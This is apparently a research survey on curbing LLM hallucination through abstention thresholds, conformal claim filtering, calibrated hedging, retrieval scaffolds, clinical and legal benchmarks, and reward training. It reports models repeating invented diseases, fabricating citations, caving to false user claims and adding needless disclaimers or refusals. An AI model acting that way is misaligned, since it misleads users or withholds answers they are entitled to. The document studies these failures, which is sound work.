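Withholding enough answers to remove most errors also removes many correct ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of its answers wrong. When its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, near the top of the range they found in published tests, it still meant discarding about 28%.

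Together, these figures suggest that the 5% is a share of all questions, not of the answers given. If so, the numbers per 100 questions would be as follows.

| Confidence signal | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Questions withheld | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 25 | 0 | 25% |
| AUROC 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 12% |
| AUROC 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | 8% |

Sending the withheld questions to a person would reduce errors but create a lot of work. Someone who answered 95% of the 59 questions correctly would make about three errors, so the combined system would make eight errors instead of 25. Kalai and colleagues measured the same trade-off when they ran a two-answer check on SimpleQA. The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44 to 14 per 100 questions but left 44 questions unanswered, and a person would have to handle all of them.

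Neither example includes an actual hand-over, and people may also struggle with the questions that are hard for a model. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people saw a system's confidence scores and accepted its high-confidence recommendations more often. Their decisions did not improve, because they also had trouble with the low-confidence cases. A hand-over is therefore most useful when the person has access to information that the model lacks, such as an editor who can phone Valpy to ask when his birthday is.

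### Searching when confidence is low

A scaffold can run a search for every question or only when the model seems unsure. Yona and colleagues argue for the second approach, because an agent that can't assess its own uncertainty will search too often or too rarely. Such an agent also can't judge how much weight to give a search result that conflicts with its own answer.

The model can search for evidence at different points in drafting. Huang describes one method that drafts the next sentence, searches if the sentence contains low-confidence tokens, and then rewrites it. Another method writes a complete draft and bases its search on that. The full draft offers more clues about what to look for, but it also contains more unsupported assumptions. If it confuses Valpy with another journalist, the search may return good evidence about that other journalist.

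Adding search results to the prompt can make a model's answers much more accurate. FreshQA is a test that includes questions about changing facts and questions with false premises. Huang reports that search results raised GPT-4's accuracy on it by 47 percentage points when every claim had to be right, and by 31 points when only the main answer counted. Increasing the number of results from one to five added 9.2 points to the stricter score, but increasing it from ten to fifteen added only 2.0.

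The FreshQA comparison measures the value of searching, but not the value of searching only when the model's confidence is low. To evaluate that approach, a developer would need to compare its error rate and number of searches with those of searching every time. The approach will also miss errors that the model makes confidently.

If the search finds a conflict, the scaffold should correct only the doubtful claim. Huang compares two editors that revised the same drafts using the same evidence. EFEC, which was specially trained, raised the score for support from sources by 12.9 points but preserved the draft's intent in only 16% of cases. RARR, which uses prompts, raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90%.

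### Deleting doubtful claims from a long answer

Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, deletes doubtful claims and gives a statistical guarantee about the text that remains. It has three steps.

1. Split. GPT-4 breaks its draft into separate claims, such as Valpy's birth date and his job at the newspaper.
2. Score. GPT-4 writes five more versions of the answer. Each claim's score is the number of versions that contain it.
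3. Remove. The scaffold deletes every claim that scores below a threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a new text.

The developer sets the threshold using drafts whose claims people have labelled true or false. For each draft, the method finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. If a false claim appears in two of the five other versions, the threshold must be above two, which also removes any true claim that appears in two or fewer.

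The method then sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest. With n labelled drafts and a tolerated failure rate α, it picks the one at position

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 50 drafts and a tolerance of 20%, 51 × 0.8 is 40.8, so the method rounds up and uses the 41st threshold. As with conformal abstention, the chance that this threshold is high enough for a new draft from the same pool is at least 41/51, or just over 80%. The method therefore guarantees that at least 80% of the final texts will contain no false claims, averaged over possible sets of labelled drafts. This guarantee does not apply to any individual text, and it counts an empty text as a success.

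Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 prompts from each of three test sets and labelled the claims themselves. About 25% of GPT-4's original biographies were free of false claims. The method raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On Natural Questions (real search queries), it raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 points and removed about a quarter of the claims. The method cut Valpy's date and place of birth from his biography, along with a claim that he was a three-time nominee for a literary award, but kept his journalism, books and teaching.

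The labelled sets were small, and the share of fully correct texts varied across random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. So a developer who labels only a few dozen drafts could miss the target by a wide margin.

### The price in content

When claims are filtered to meet a stricter factuality target, less of the answer remains. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues tested claim filtering on models that had reference documents to work from. At high targets, the filter often returned an empty or uninformative answer. They therefore recommend reporting how many answers still contain at least one claim, and how many contain enough correct information to answer the question. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) and *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) describe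 the same trade-off in systems that search several times before they answer.

Training doesn't remove the trade-off either. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trained a model to drop its least certain details when the user asks for greater accuracy. At the strictest setting, 23.6% of its outputs contained only verified facts, compared with none from the other methods tested. The rest of the trained model's outputs still contained something unverified.

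Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the labelled data don't match the data in use. They set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers sometimes fell below the target, most clearly on mathematics. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the share dropped sharply. Adding similar false claims to the labelled data could restore the target, but it left many more answers empty.

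Scoring the claims can take little computation if a reference document is available. A small model that checks whether the document supports a claim performed as well as much larger language models. The reported saving in computation is more than 100-fold, although the paper's own estimates for a single pass imply about 29-fold compared with gpt-oss-20b. These small checkers can't help with closed-book answers, which have no reference document to check against.

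Deletion works best when the claims don't depend on each other. The rest of Valpy's biography is unaffected if his birth date is removed, but a step in a proof can lose its support when the step before it is deleted. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning by mapping which claims depend on which. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that a reliable map may not be available in practice.

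### Whether hedges match the model's uncertainty

Flagging an answer keeps information that deletion would lose, but the flag has to reflect real doubt. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured this by comparing two numbers for each claim. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only from its wording. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers that don't contradict it. The faithfulness of an answer is

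1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence| over its claims.

If 12 of 20 further answers are compatible with a birth date, the model's confidence in that date is 0.6. Stating the date without a hedge has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.6, while a hedge that readers take to mean 60% has a faithfulness of 1. To compare models, the researchers averaged the faithfulness scores so that every level of confidence counted equally, which gives a model that never hedges a score of about 0.5.

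Five GPT and Gemini models answered questions from PopQA and Natural Questions. Without special instructions, none of them hedged, and their scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. When the prompt asked them to hedge uncertain answers, most scores barely rose. The best was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA. The models often hedged on consistent answers and sounded certain about inconsistent ones.

Another prompt asked for a "coarser (less specific) answer" when the model was unsure of the details. Scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.54. Less specific answers may still be useful despite these scores, because a model that states "the early 1940s" without a hedge will score about 0.5 even if the claim is very likely to be right.

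Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a request to express uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each set. The wording of the request made little consistent difference. Their method, MetaFaith, uses a language model to write instructions telling the answering model to reflect on its confidence before expressing it. This improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers in 83% of comparisons.

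Even so, the same phrase can mean different things on different subjects. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, calculated how consistent answers from 13 models were when the models used a given phrase, such as "I think". For GPT-5, a phrase's average predicted the consistency of new answers to within 0.11 on the same kind of task, but only to within 0.26 on a different kind. Phrases ranked in a similar order across tasks, but much of that similarity came from the split between hedged and unhedged statements. When the researchers left out unhedged statements, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

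A developer can avoid this problem by basing the wording on a measured score instead of leaving it to the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites the hedges in a finished answer to match such a score, and reports better results than prompting. The score that works best comes from sampling several answers, so it takes about as much computation as a consistency check. It also has the same weakness, because even a perfectly faithful model would state an error without a hedge if it repeated that error across samples.

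### How readers respond to flags

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers included first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often, and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

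Readers can also be too confident in an answer that contains no hedge. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared readers' confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence. Readers overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's confidence brought readers' confidence closer to the model's and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

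Small changes in an answer's wording can greatly affect whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with a given phrase.

| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

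All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But the gap between 4% and 52% is large. A scaffold also has few phrases for expressing a 30% chance.

Relying less on a model helps readers only if they reject wrong answers more often than right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a result in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy.

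The largest of the newer studies found small effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some screenshots included a high or low confidence label, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers labelled high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, so the labels influenced readers about as much as whether the answer was correct. Participants only rated a static image, and the effects might be larger if they had to act on the answer.

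Participants then learned whether the answer was correct. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. A high-confidence label on a wrong answer reduced trust more than a low-confidence label on a right one. Warren and colleagues conclude that labels should err on the side of caution.

In interviews, eight people disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. A flag that gives its reason, such as "I gave different birth dates when I tried again", leaves less room for these misunderstandings than "60% confident".

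*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer.

### Too many flags

A warning attached to every answer doesn't help readers decide which answers to check, and they may stop noticing it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes this "warning fatigue" in people who repeatedly see the same disclaimer.

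Current models often give generic advice. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models and found that 85% recommended consulting a professional. This advice may be sensible for a patient, but it also appeared in 66% of the answers to questions written from a clinician's point of view. Separate disclaimers that the model was not qualified to give medical advice appeared in 11% of all answers, but in 91% of those from Qwen 3.5 Plus.

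Benchmarks can discourage needless disclaimers. *WildSEEK* (2026) awards a point for a prominent, specific disclaimer where an answer stands in for professional judgement, and for leaving disclaimers out where they aren't needed. But its description of an answer that earns no point covers only missing disclaimers, so a grader might still accept a needless one.

The usual response to over-flagging is to flag only the doubtful claim. In Valpy's biography, a note beside the birth date would let the reader trust the rest. Some evidence supports this. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) showed people several designs for marking how reliable an answer was. Participants who had rated the unmarked answer as accurate lowered their trust after seeing the marks, particularly when the marks applied to individual phrases. Those who had rated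 it as inaccurate raised their trust.

Precise flags can still lead readers to reject correct information. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, but also more likely to reject right ones. None of these studies followed readers long enough to show whether precise flags prevent warning fatigue.

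Flags on individual claims also become less informative when errors are rare. Suppose a model writes 100 claims, 10 of them false, and a checker flags 80% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones. It flags 8 false claims and 18 true ones, so more than two thirds of the flags are false alarms. If a stricter threshold flagged only 5 false claims and 2 true ones, most flags would mark real errors, but half of the errors would go unflagged.

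## Tests in medicine, law and long conversations

Most tests of scaffolds use short questions that contain no mistakes. In practice, a doctor's question may include a wrong detail, and a lawyer may ask for a document that cites dozens of cases. Some studies of this kind of work compare a model with and without a scaffold. Others only count failures, so they can show where models fail but not whether a scaffold would help.

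### Invented details in clinical cases

A false-premise question assumes something that isn't true. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* describes how researchers at its medical school in New York tested models on such questions. They wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. They ran the cases once with no guidance and once with a line added to the prompt warning that the information might be inaccurate.

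According to HealthDay, the 300 cases contained invented details such as a lab test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". Without the warning, the six models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. One response described "Helkand Disease", which does not exist, as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

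The study was a controlled test of a scaffold, running the same cases with and without the warning. In a blog post about the study, the software company Respan gives an average failure rate of 65.9% without the warning and 44.2% with it. That is a reduction of about a third, although one of the researchers says errors were cut "nearly in half". Changing the temperature did not help.

The warning had a much larger effect on a newer model. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single cautionary prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. The difference from the first study may come from the model, the wording of the prompt, or both.

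But every case in the first study contained a false detail, so the warning was always justified. A model that questioned every unfamiliar term would have scored perfectly. Before using such a warning, a developer should also test it on cases that mention real but rare diseases and count how often the model wrongly rejects them. Without that count, the results show how often the warning catches errors but not how often the model keeps correct answers.

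Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports on a Mount Sinai-led experiment with 20 models, in which short reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% overall and lowered the rate for 19 of the models. This was also a controlled comparison, but it measured unsafe choices, which a model can make without inventing anything.

False details can also reach a model through documents. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 study in which models repeated false medical claims researchers had placed in realistic hospital notes. A scaffold that checks an answer only against the supplied notes would not catch those claims.

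Fabrications also differ in how much harm they can do. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. They argue that an ordinary hallucination rate counts an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol equally, though a clinician who acted on them would do very different things. Their audit did not include a scaffold, but the same problem affects any test of one. A scaffold that removed many false citations but left the false protocols could show a large improvement while making patients little safer.

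### Declining clinical questions

Models abstain more often on medical questions when they are allowed to decline, as they do on short factual questions. *Augmenting large language models with clinical knowledge graph* tested models on questions about giving patients fluids around the time of surgery. When the researchers added a "Don't Know" option, the abstention rate rose from 2.68% to 20.01%. With the option available, adding material from a database of linked medical facts raised the rate from 17.86% to 35.00%.

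The paper treats these increases as a gain in honesty, but an abstention rate alone can't show that. The question format may also have changed between conditions. The text describes multiple-choice questions in both, but a caption calls the second set open-ended.

*Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* reviews two earlier benchmarks, AbstentionBench and MedAbstain, in which an explicit option to abstain also consistently led to safer behaviour. Larger models and more structured prompts brought little improvement.

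*Confident but unsupported* tested a stricter rule on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which assessed whether drugs cause liver injury. In one condition, the models answered from memory. In the other, they received a packet of evidence and an instruction to abstain if it contained nothing direct about the drug. For drugs with no direct evidence in the packet, the models abstained between 5.3% and 33.3% of the time when they answered from memory, and every time under the rule.

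By contrast, models often ignore scoring rules that state a penalty for errors. This is probably because a model can follow the evidence rule by inspecting a text, whereas responding to a penalty requires it to estimate its own chance of being right.

The rule also withholds some correct answers. The drugs without direct evidence included eight that the researchers had chosen as known causes of liver injury, so a model that answered "yes" from memory would have been right. When the researchers searched the titles and abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical papers, they found direct evidence for four of the eight that was missing from the packet. The number of correct answers such a rule withholds therefore depends on the search that fills the packet.

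*M3* shows a different failure in a system that lets people query a hospital database in ordinary language. Using the open model gpt-oss-20B, the researchers gave the system 100 questions the database could not answer.

| Response to an unanswerable question | Number |
|---|---|
| Declined correctly | 69 |
| Answered from general knowledge | 15 |
| Ran a real database query and misdescribed the result | 12 |
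| Other, such as asking for clarification | 4 |

This failure rate has no comparison, so it can't show how much any instruction contributed. The 12 misdescribed queries still matter for scaffold design. Each answer was based on real data, so it would have passed a check only for whether it had a source. To catch the error, the check would need to compare the meaning of the query with the question.

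### Invented legal citations

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which combines original research with public datasets, reports that courts have received more than 1,000 filings containing invented citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that some judges' orders contain them too. The number of known cases can rise because models invent more citations, more lawyers use models, or more people check, so it is weak evidence of how reliable any model is.

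*Who Checks the Citations?* gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and calculated the share of citations that were invented. The share did not fall consistently from one generation to the next, and it was significantly higher for GPT-5.1 than for the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less well-known ones, which are harder to verify. A lawyer using a newer model could therefore have more false citations to find even if the share had stayed the same.

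Models do worst when they must recall the right case from memory. For *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) built closed-book tasks from American judicial opinions. On the tasks that required the most recall, 20 of 21 models gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time. Larger models and models trained on legal text did only slightly better. The measure includes answers that overlap little with the expected authorities, so some answers counted as misleading may name real cases.

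Searching for sources seems to help. *Commit or Abstain?* cites earlier studies in which commercial research tools with document retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries and general-purpose models on at least 58%. The two results come from different studies, so they don't show how much retrieval helps. A fair test would compare one model's answers to the same questions with and without retrieval.

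There seems to be no controlled test of whether asking a model to verify its own legal citations reduces the number it invents. *LegalCiteBench* includes tasks on finding and correcting citation errors, but as well as having these skills, a drafting scaffold must leave correct citations alone. A check without outside sources would also rely on the same memory that produced the citation.

Looking up each citation in a database avoids that problem, but the measured hallucination rate then depends on the database. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same outputs from four systems against two snapshots of a national registry of court decisions, made ten weeks apart. Between snapshots, the measured rate fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%, and the ranking of the systems changed.

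Suppose a document has 100 citations, of which 18 are missing from the less complete registry and only 1 is missing from the more complete one. If the second registry is right, a scaffold that deleted every citation missing from the first would remove 17 real citations along with one false one. After a failed lookup, it is better to search somewhere else or ask a lawyer than to delete the citation automatically.

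### Real sources with invented contents

A genuine citation can also fail to support the claim attached to it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in conversations about law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation begins with one of 950 opening questions and lasts three turns. A second model plays the user, reading the conversation so far and writing each follow-up question. The tested model is prompted to cite its sources in the text.

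Except in programming, an automated judge then picks out individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads them in full where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't fully support what the model wrote. For programming, the judge marks a whole response as a hallucination if its code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

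The researchers ran two of the models with and without web search. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

| Field | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | The same, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
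| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. But the rates were slightly higher with search for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Claude on programming. Because the benchmark compares each model with and without search, the results are reasonable evidence for giving a model access to sources. They aren't evidence about self-checking, because the benchmark doesn't test a scaffold that reviews the answers.

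For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also separated wrong references from unsupported content. Since every claim with a wrong reference counts as a hallucination, their figures allow an estimate, given in the last column, of the hallucinations that would remain if a scaffold deleted all such claims.

| Model | Hallucinated claims | Wrong reference | Contents not supported | Hallucinated claims after deleting wrong references |
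|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 75.3% | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| The same, with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| The same, with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |

Even a perfect check that the cited papers exist would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved. With search on, such a check would hardly change GPT-5.2's rate. The scaffold has to open each paper and compare it with the claim. This can be difficult because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models could not open directly from search results.

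The rates come from a strict judge. It marks a claim as unsupported if the source backs only part of it, so some of these hallucinations are exaggerations. In a check of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with the human verdict on a claim's content 87.9% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce confabulation. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Both models cited more sources when they reasoned more, which gave them more chances to make errors.

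### Obscure subjects and invented ones

Fan and colleagues ran a separate test with 350 short questions, some about works that don't exist and some about real but obscure ones. One asked who wrote an invented paper, and another asked for the dimensions of a painting by a little-known artist. Models tended to abstain when the work was invented and to make up an answer when it was real but obscure.

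The researchers suggest that the training data contains a few traces of an obscure subject, enough to prompt a guess, but none of an invented one. This fits the finding that recognising a name can make a model less likely to decline to answer. It also means that testing a scaffold only on invented subjects will overstate how well it works.

The question in this test was about the paper's title. In the clinical studies, where models readily accepted invented diseases, the disease was one detail in a case that otherwise looked normal, and the model had a different task. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict.

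If that explains the difference, a scaffold could pull out the unusual terms in a case, ask about each one in a separate call, such as "What is Helkand disease?", and warn the user if the model didn't recognise a term. This resembles the separate check questions in Chain-of-Verification, but applied to the user's text instead of the model's draft. The scaffold needs a direct test, including on real but rare diseases, which the model might not recognise or might describe wrongly.

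### Errors carried through a conversation

In HalluHard, hallucination rates rose in later turns for law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues argue that the models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation. To support this, they counted how many wrong references from the first answer reappeared later.

| Model | Wrong references in the first turn | Repeated later | Share |
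|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Some fabrications clearly recur, but most don't reappear as the same reference. The counts also can't show that the first mistake caused the second. A model that has learned a false association may give the same wrong reference whenever the subject comes up, even in a new conversation. Follow-up questions may also be harder because they ask for more detail. In programming, where follow-ups tended to narrow the task to fixing a particular function, the rate fell over the conversation.

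Researchers could settle this by asking a model the same follow-up question with its original first answer, a corrected one, or no first answer in the conversation history. If the correction reduced later errors, a scaffold should check each answer before adding it to the history. If it made no difference, the developer could check only the answer that the user is about to read.

Long conversations also give users more chances to talk a model out of a correct answer. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models gave up accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. The false claim came from the user, so checking the model's earlier statements would not have prevented the error. The scaffold would have to ask the original question again without the user's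 objection and compare the two answers.

### Public chatbots from day to day

People who use a public chatbot usually see only one answer, so they can't tell whether it would have been different the day before. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the first ten weeks. The charity's fact-checkers annotated repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They judged the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

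Many answers were accurate, and on some of the more sensitive questions, no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the question. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. There were also a handful of clear inconsistencies. The report's subtitle describes the chatbots as having "a confidence problem".

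Full Fact observed failures and did not test a remedy. Its daily questions resemble a consistency check spread over time, but it is harder to tell why the answers disagree. A company may have updated the model, a web search may have returned different pages, or the facts may have changed. Asking several times within a few minutes would rule out most of these explanations but miss differences that appear only from one day to the next.

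If a chatbot gives the same outdated figure every time, the scaffold needs to find the source's date and check for a newer source to catch the error. When rules vary by region, the scaffold needs to do something else, such as ask users where they live or list the exceptions.

The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested models on questions about British public services with its CitizenQuery-UK benchmark and found that accuracy varied greatly. Giving the models examples to follow, a common prompting technique, made their answers shorter, less accurate and reliant on information that the government's website did not support. These examples showed models how to answer, so the result doesn't rule out using examples to teach a model when to decline. However, developers should test any prompt with examples against the same prompt without them.

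## Models trained to check themselves and decline

Developers can also train a model to check its answers, or to decline to give them, without any special prompt. The model then does some of what a scaffold would otherwise do. A few studies compare prompts, outside checks and training on the same model, which helps to show how much a scaffold still adds after training.

### How training to reason can discourage declining

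Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers often train them to do this with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, a program compares the final answers with the answer key, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, so "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong guess. Accuracy leaderboards also favor guessing, but in this training the score directly changes the model's weights.

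Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested for the effect in *AbstentionBench*, using more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models were 24% worse on average at declining when they should have, and often made up the missing information. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science.

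The reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution, yet still answer it. A prompt can make some use of this internal signal. When Kirichenko and colleagues added standing instructions describing when not to answer, both kinds of model declined more often, with no significant increase in needless refusals.

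These models date from 2025 or earlier. Also, a question with no answer is different from one whose answer the model can't recall. Not all newer reasoning models share the problem, since GPT-5-mini declined far more SimpleQA questions than the older o4-mini did.

### Rewarding a model for declining

Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, changes the reward so that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer incurs a fixed penalty. The ideal confidence threshold for answering is the same as when a prompt states that penalty, but the model learns it from thousands of scored attempts.

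The researchers trained a separate copy of a model for each penalty. They used Qwen3.5-4B for hard competition problems from the MATH dataset and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B for medical exam questions from MedMCQA. The table gives results per 100 questions.

| Penalty in training | MATH: right | MATH: wrong | MATH: declined | Medical: right | Medical: wrong | Medical: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
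| 0 | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 31.9 | 21.9 | 46.2 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 15.9 | 5.2 | 78.9 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | under 1 | under 1 | over 99 |

On MATH, a penalty of 1 removed 45% of the errors and only 1% of the right answers. On the medical questions, it removed 56% of the errors but also 36% of the right answers.

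The questions each model declined help explain the difference. The MATH model trained without a penalty correctly answered only 34% of the problems that the penalty-1 model usually declined, compared with 88% of all problems. On the medical questions, the corresponding figures were 38% and 50%, so the medical model declined questions that were only somewhat harder than average. This fits the idea that a model has more to check when it reasons than when it recalls a fact, although the medical model was also smaller.

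In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward for declining. On MedMCQA, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B declined 7% of the questions when the reward was −0.25, 78% when it was 0, and all of them when it was 0.3. At a reward of 0.3, answering is worthwhile only above 65% certainty, and the untrained model got about 47% right. Declining every question was therefore its best option unless it could tell which ones it knew.

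Qwen3 4B did better with the same reward. Compared with the untrained model, which could also decline to answer, it gave 17 fewer wrong answers and 17 fewer right answers per 100 questions. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so small differences are weak evidence.

The reward did not teach Granite to decline mathematics problems, because the model almost never answered them with "I don't know" before training, so there was nothing to reinforce. The researchers then first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After this step and the reward training, Granite answered 35% of the problems correctly and 26% incorrectly. Reward training alone, with a somewhat different reward for declining, had produced 66% correct and 34% incorrect answers. With the added step, the model gave 31 fewer correct answers per 100 problems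 but only 8 fewer incorrect ones.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach trains the model to report its confidence and leaves the decision to code. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call theirs RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q. Its reward is

y − (q − y)²,

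where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one with 90% confidence loses 0.81, and a wrong one with 10% confidence loses 0.01.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and an accurate confidence. A logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score lacks this property. With it, an answer that is 50% likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 even with accurate confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would have an expected reward of 0, so training would favour it.

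Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on a version of HotpotQA that supplies paragraphs but sometimes leaves out the relevant ones. They also tested prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty, both with RLCR and with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. ECE is expected calibration error, for which lower is better.

| Training reward | Prompt asks for analysis | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other test sets |
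|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong only | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

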